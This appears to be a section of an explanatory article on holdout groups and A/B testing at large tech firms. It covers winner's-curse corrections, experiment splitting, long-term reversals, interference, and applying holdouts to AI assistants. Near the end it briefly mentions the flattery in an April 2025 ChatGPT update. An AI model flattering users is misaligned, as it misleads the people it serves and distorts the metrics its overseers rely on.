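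With a holdout group of 1%, even the comparison with everyone else has a typical error of 0.5 points. Martini therefore advises companies without Facebook's scale against using groups that small. According to Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, most product teams on Facebook's main app hold out 1% to 5% of users for six months, then release them and pick a new group. The six-month period matches the company's cycle of goals and performance reviews.

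Engineers must maintain two versions of the code because the old version has to remain available throughout. Etsy exempts some changes that it can't maintain in two versions for a whole quarter, so its holdout groups don't measure them. The method also works poorly for people who aren't logged in. A website identifies them by cookies, so someone who clears their cookies or switches devices may move unnoticed from the holdout group to the new version.

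### How much of the summed gain is real

The best-known comparison comes from the travel company Airbnb. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) proposed a way to estimate and subtract the inflation that selection adds to a summed total. GrowthBook, which sells holdout software, reports that at Airbnb the plain sum was twice the effect measured with a holdout group, and the corrected sum was still 1.3 times as large. GrowthBook's account is second-hand and gives no margins of error.

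For example, if the holdout group had shown a gain of 5%, the plain sum would have been 10% and the corrected sum 6.5%. The correction would have removed 3.5 of the 5 excess percentage points. Fading novelty and interactions between changes, which a correction for luck does not address, could explain the rest. The correction or the holdout result could also have been somewhat wrong.

In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler shrank each Amazon test result with the formula from the example above, extended to allow for a nonzero average true effect. For the changes that met the launch criteria in 2023, the corrected total was 41% of the plain sum. Kessler did not check this against a holdout group, so the 41% depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. In simulations, the corrected total was more accurate than the plain sum unless the true effects varied more than twice as much as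 Amazon had assumed.

The correction also changed which teams looked most productive. One of Amazon's 12 product groups kept 58% of its reported gain and rose from sixth place to third, while another kept only a fifth. A company that divides its budget by reported gains may therefore reward the groups with the noisiest tests.

Shrinking every result by the same fraction understates the occasional change that really is much better. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, try to avoid this at Meta by shrinking large effects less, because luck alone would hardly ever produce them and they probably come from unusually good changes. With the numbers from the example, their formula turns a measured gain of 1% into 0.24%, close to the 0.2% that uniform shrinkage gives. A measured gain of 4% becomes 3.2% instead of 0.8%.

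Mudd and colleagues checked this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. The original estimates had an average error of 1.28 thousandths when compared with the repeat results. Uniform shrinkage reduced it to 1.12, and the new method to 1.01. The repeats contain noise too, so even a perfect correction would have left some error.

Neither kind of shrinkage helps if a team tests the same change several times and counts only the tests it passes. Mudd and colleagues point out that such results need a further correction for how the team selected them. A team that resubmits one prompt change until it passes would need this correction.

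### Splitting each experiment

A company can also remove luck from the winner's measured gain, without assuming anything about the distribution of true effects, by picking the winner using some of a test's users and measuring its gain on the others. But the choice is then based on fewer users, so it is slightly worse than the one the company would make using all of them.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, reduce this problem at Netflix by dividing each test's users into several parts. They pick the winner using all parts but one, measure it on the remaining part, and repeat this for each part. In the example of 100 tests with an error of 1%, shipping every gain yields a true total of 8.9%, but the measured gains add up to 45%. Splitting the users into halves would give an average estimate of 6.7%, and splitting them into tenths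 would give 8.5%.

Chou and colleagues used the method to choose a launch rule, the rule for deciding which version of a feature Netflix releases after a test. Netflix wants to improve long-term outcomes, such as how many subscribers stay, but a single test can rarely measure an effect on them. Its launch rule therefore relied on a substitute measure that responds faster.

Past tests can make a metric look like a good substitute for retention when it isn't. Suppose the viewers who get a new feature happen to be slightly more enthusiastic than the rest. They will click more and keep their subscriptions longer, even if the feature does nothing. After many such tests, clicks will seem to predict retention, and the company may start shipping clickbait. Adding more tests of the same size does not fix this, but splitting the viewers in each test does, because the company can then pick the winner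 using one set of viewers and measure retention on another.

The researchers applied several launch rules to 123 past tests. The old rule shipped the version with the largest statistically significant gain on Netflix's existing substitute for its long-term goal. The rule they recommended used a new substitute to pick the winner and required a significant gain on either the old or the new one. They estimated that this rule would have raised the total gain in the long-term goal by more than 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

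The evidence for the 33% is only suggestive. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so if the rules were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7% to 9% of the time. Chou and colleagues had also tried other rules on the same 123 tests, so selecting this one may have slightly inflated the estimate. They still thought the change worthwhile because the possible gain was large and the new rule was easy to introduce. The figure is also an estimate for past tests, not a measurement of what happened after Netflix switched.

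Splitting removed a clear error. The plain estimates made the recommended rule look far better than a simpler one that used only the new substitute, but after splitting, the two were about equally good.

Splitting assumes that the effect of one change doesn't depend on which others the company ships. Chou and colleagues think this is roughly true at Netflix, where most changes are modest and affect different parts of the service. It is less likely to be true when ten teams edit one system prompt, so a company doing that would still need a holdout group to measure the combined effect.

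### Two weeks, two months and two years

Most A/B tests end within weeks, while companies care about results over quarters or years. Sigerson and colleagues asked how often this mismatch leads to wrong decisions. The experts at their workshop largely agreed that initially helpful changes rarely turn out to be harmful. Netflix researchers had found that launch decisions at two weeks matched those at two months in 95% of 200 tests.

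That figure is less reassuring if few changes qualify for launch. If 20 of the 200 changes had qualified at two weeks, a 5% disagreement rate would mean 10 changes with conflicting decisions, so in the worst case half of the launches would have been mistakes by the two-month standard. Two months may also be too short.

Facebook gave a random group of users a version of its feed with fewer quality filters, including those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. A company relying on the one-month result would have removed the filters.

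Other cases in the workshop paper follow the same pattern:

- **Notifications:** Facebook began sending people only the relevant ones. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
- **Video rankings:** YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group.

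The workshop's participants thought published research exaggerates how common such reversals are, because reversals make better stories. They also said that reversals occur mostly with a few kinds of change, such as those to content quality or prices. *The Price is Right* (Le and Deng, 2023) studies Airbnb's pricing, where the best price for a night depends on how soon that night is. A short test can therefore favour the pricing method that earns less in the long run.

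Even if an effect keeps its direction, its size can change a lot. At the music service Pandora, some effects of showing more or fewer ads were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

A company could reserve long tests for the kinds of changes whose effects have reversed before, since running every test for a year would be wasteful. For an AI assistant, these probably include changes to its tone or to how readily it agrees with users. A holdout group that covers all changes is a poor substitute for a long test of each one, because it can't show which change caused a decline.

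### When users or models affect each other

An A/B test assumes that giving one person a new version does not affect anyone else, which is often false in a marketplace. Suppose 100 guests are choosing between two equal groups of homes, and a new feature makes one group more attractive. If that group gets 55 bookings and the other gets 45, the feature seems to raise bookings by 22%, but there may still be only 100 bookings once every home has it.

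Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured this error in a test of Airbnb's fees (*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, 2025). They compared the usual method, which assigns each home separately, with assigning clusters of homes together, which means fewer competing homes get different versions. At least 20% of the effect measured with the usual method came from interference. A holdout group has the same weakness because it is also an A/B test.

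Holdout groups can also distort other tests. For example, a new file-sharing feature may work only if both people have it. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) shows that in a small test of such a feature, users lose a share of its benefits equal to the size of the holdout group. A 5% group makes little difference, but a 20% group would make the feature look about a fifth less effective unless analysts correct for it.

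Models that learn from users' behavior cause a different problem. Suppose the holdout group keeps a recommendation model from January while everyone else gets one that the company retrains every week. By June, the old model has no training data on recent products, so the new one performs better even if the teams' design changes were worthless. Martini recommends giving both models equally recent training data.

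But if both models train on everyone's data, the old one learns from behavior that the new features produced. Some of the improvement may then spread to the holdout group and make the measured difference too small. Training each model only on its own users' data would prevent this, but the old model would have 5% of the data and the new one 95%, so the measured difference could partly reflect the amount of training data.

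### What held-out users lose, and what the company counts

If the changes are good, people in the holdout group have a worse product for months, which is one reason to keep the group small and end the holdout on a fixed date. The harm isn't always trivial. Facebook learned the value of its quality filters by leaving some users with less protection from clickbait for two years. A company should not withhold security fixes or repairs to harmful behavior from anyone, even though it then can't use the holdout group to measure their effects.

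Running a test for longer also doesn't fix a bad metric. A holdout group judged by user approval would have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update only if users had tired of it. Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately gave some users less relevant results. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same tasks, and gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches could have mistaken the extra effort for success. Similarly, an AI assistant that needs three attempts to answer a question will receive more messages than one that answers correctly the first time.

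Metrics can also lose their meaning once teams try to raise them. One workshop participant gave the example of a company finding that people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, 7-day activity will rise, but 60-day activity may not.

### Holding out users of an AI assistant

None of the figures above come from a chatbot or a coding assistant. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that predicting long-term effects may be a similar problem for chatbots, where the changes are to the model or the system prompt instead of a ranking algorithm. They do not cover holdout groups that measure many changes together.

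For such a product, the company would have to keep the old model, system prompt and tools together. This is expensive if the old model needs its own servers, and impossible if an outside supplier withdraws the model. If the assistant searches a document index, the index should stay up to date for both groups, or the comparison will partly measure the age of the documents.

A holdout group could have given Anthropic a baseline when users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, but it might not have settled the matter quickly. In the earlier example, a fault affected 5% of 10,000 daily sessions. With 5% of all sessions in a holdout group, the expected difference in bad ratings after a month would be about 1.7 times its typical chance variation. If the engineers knew to compare only the affected kind of session, the difference would be about five times the chance variation after two weeks.
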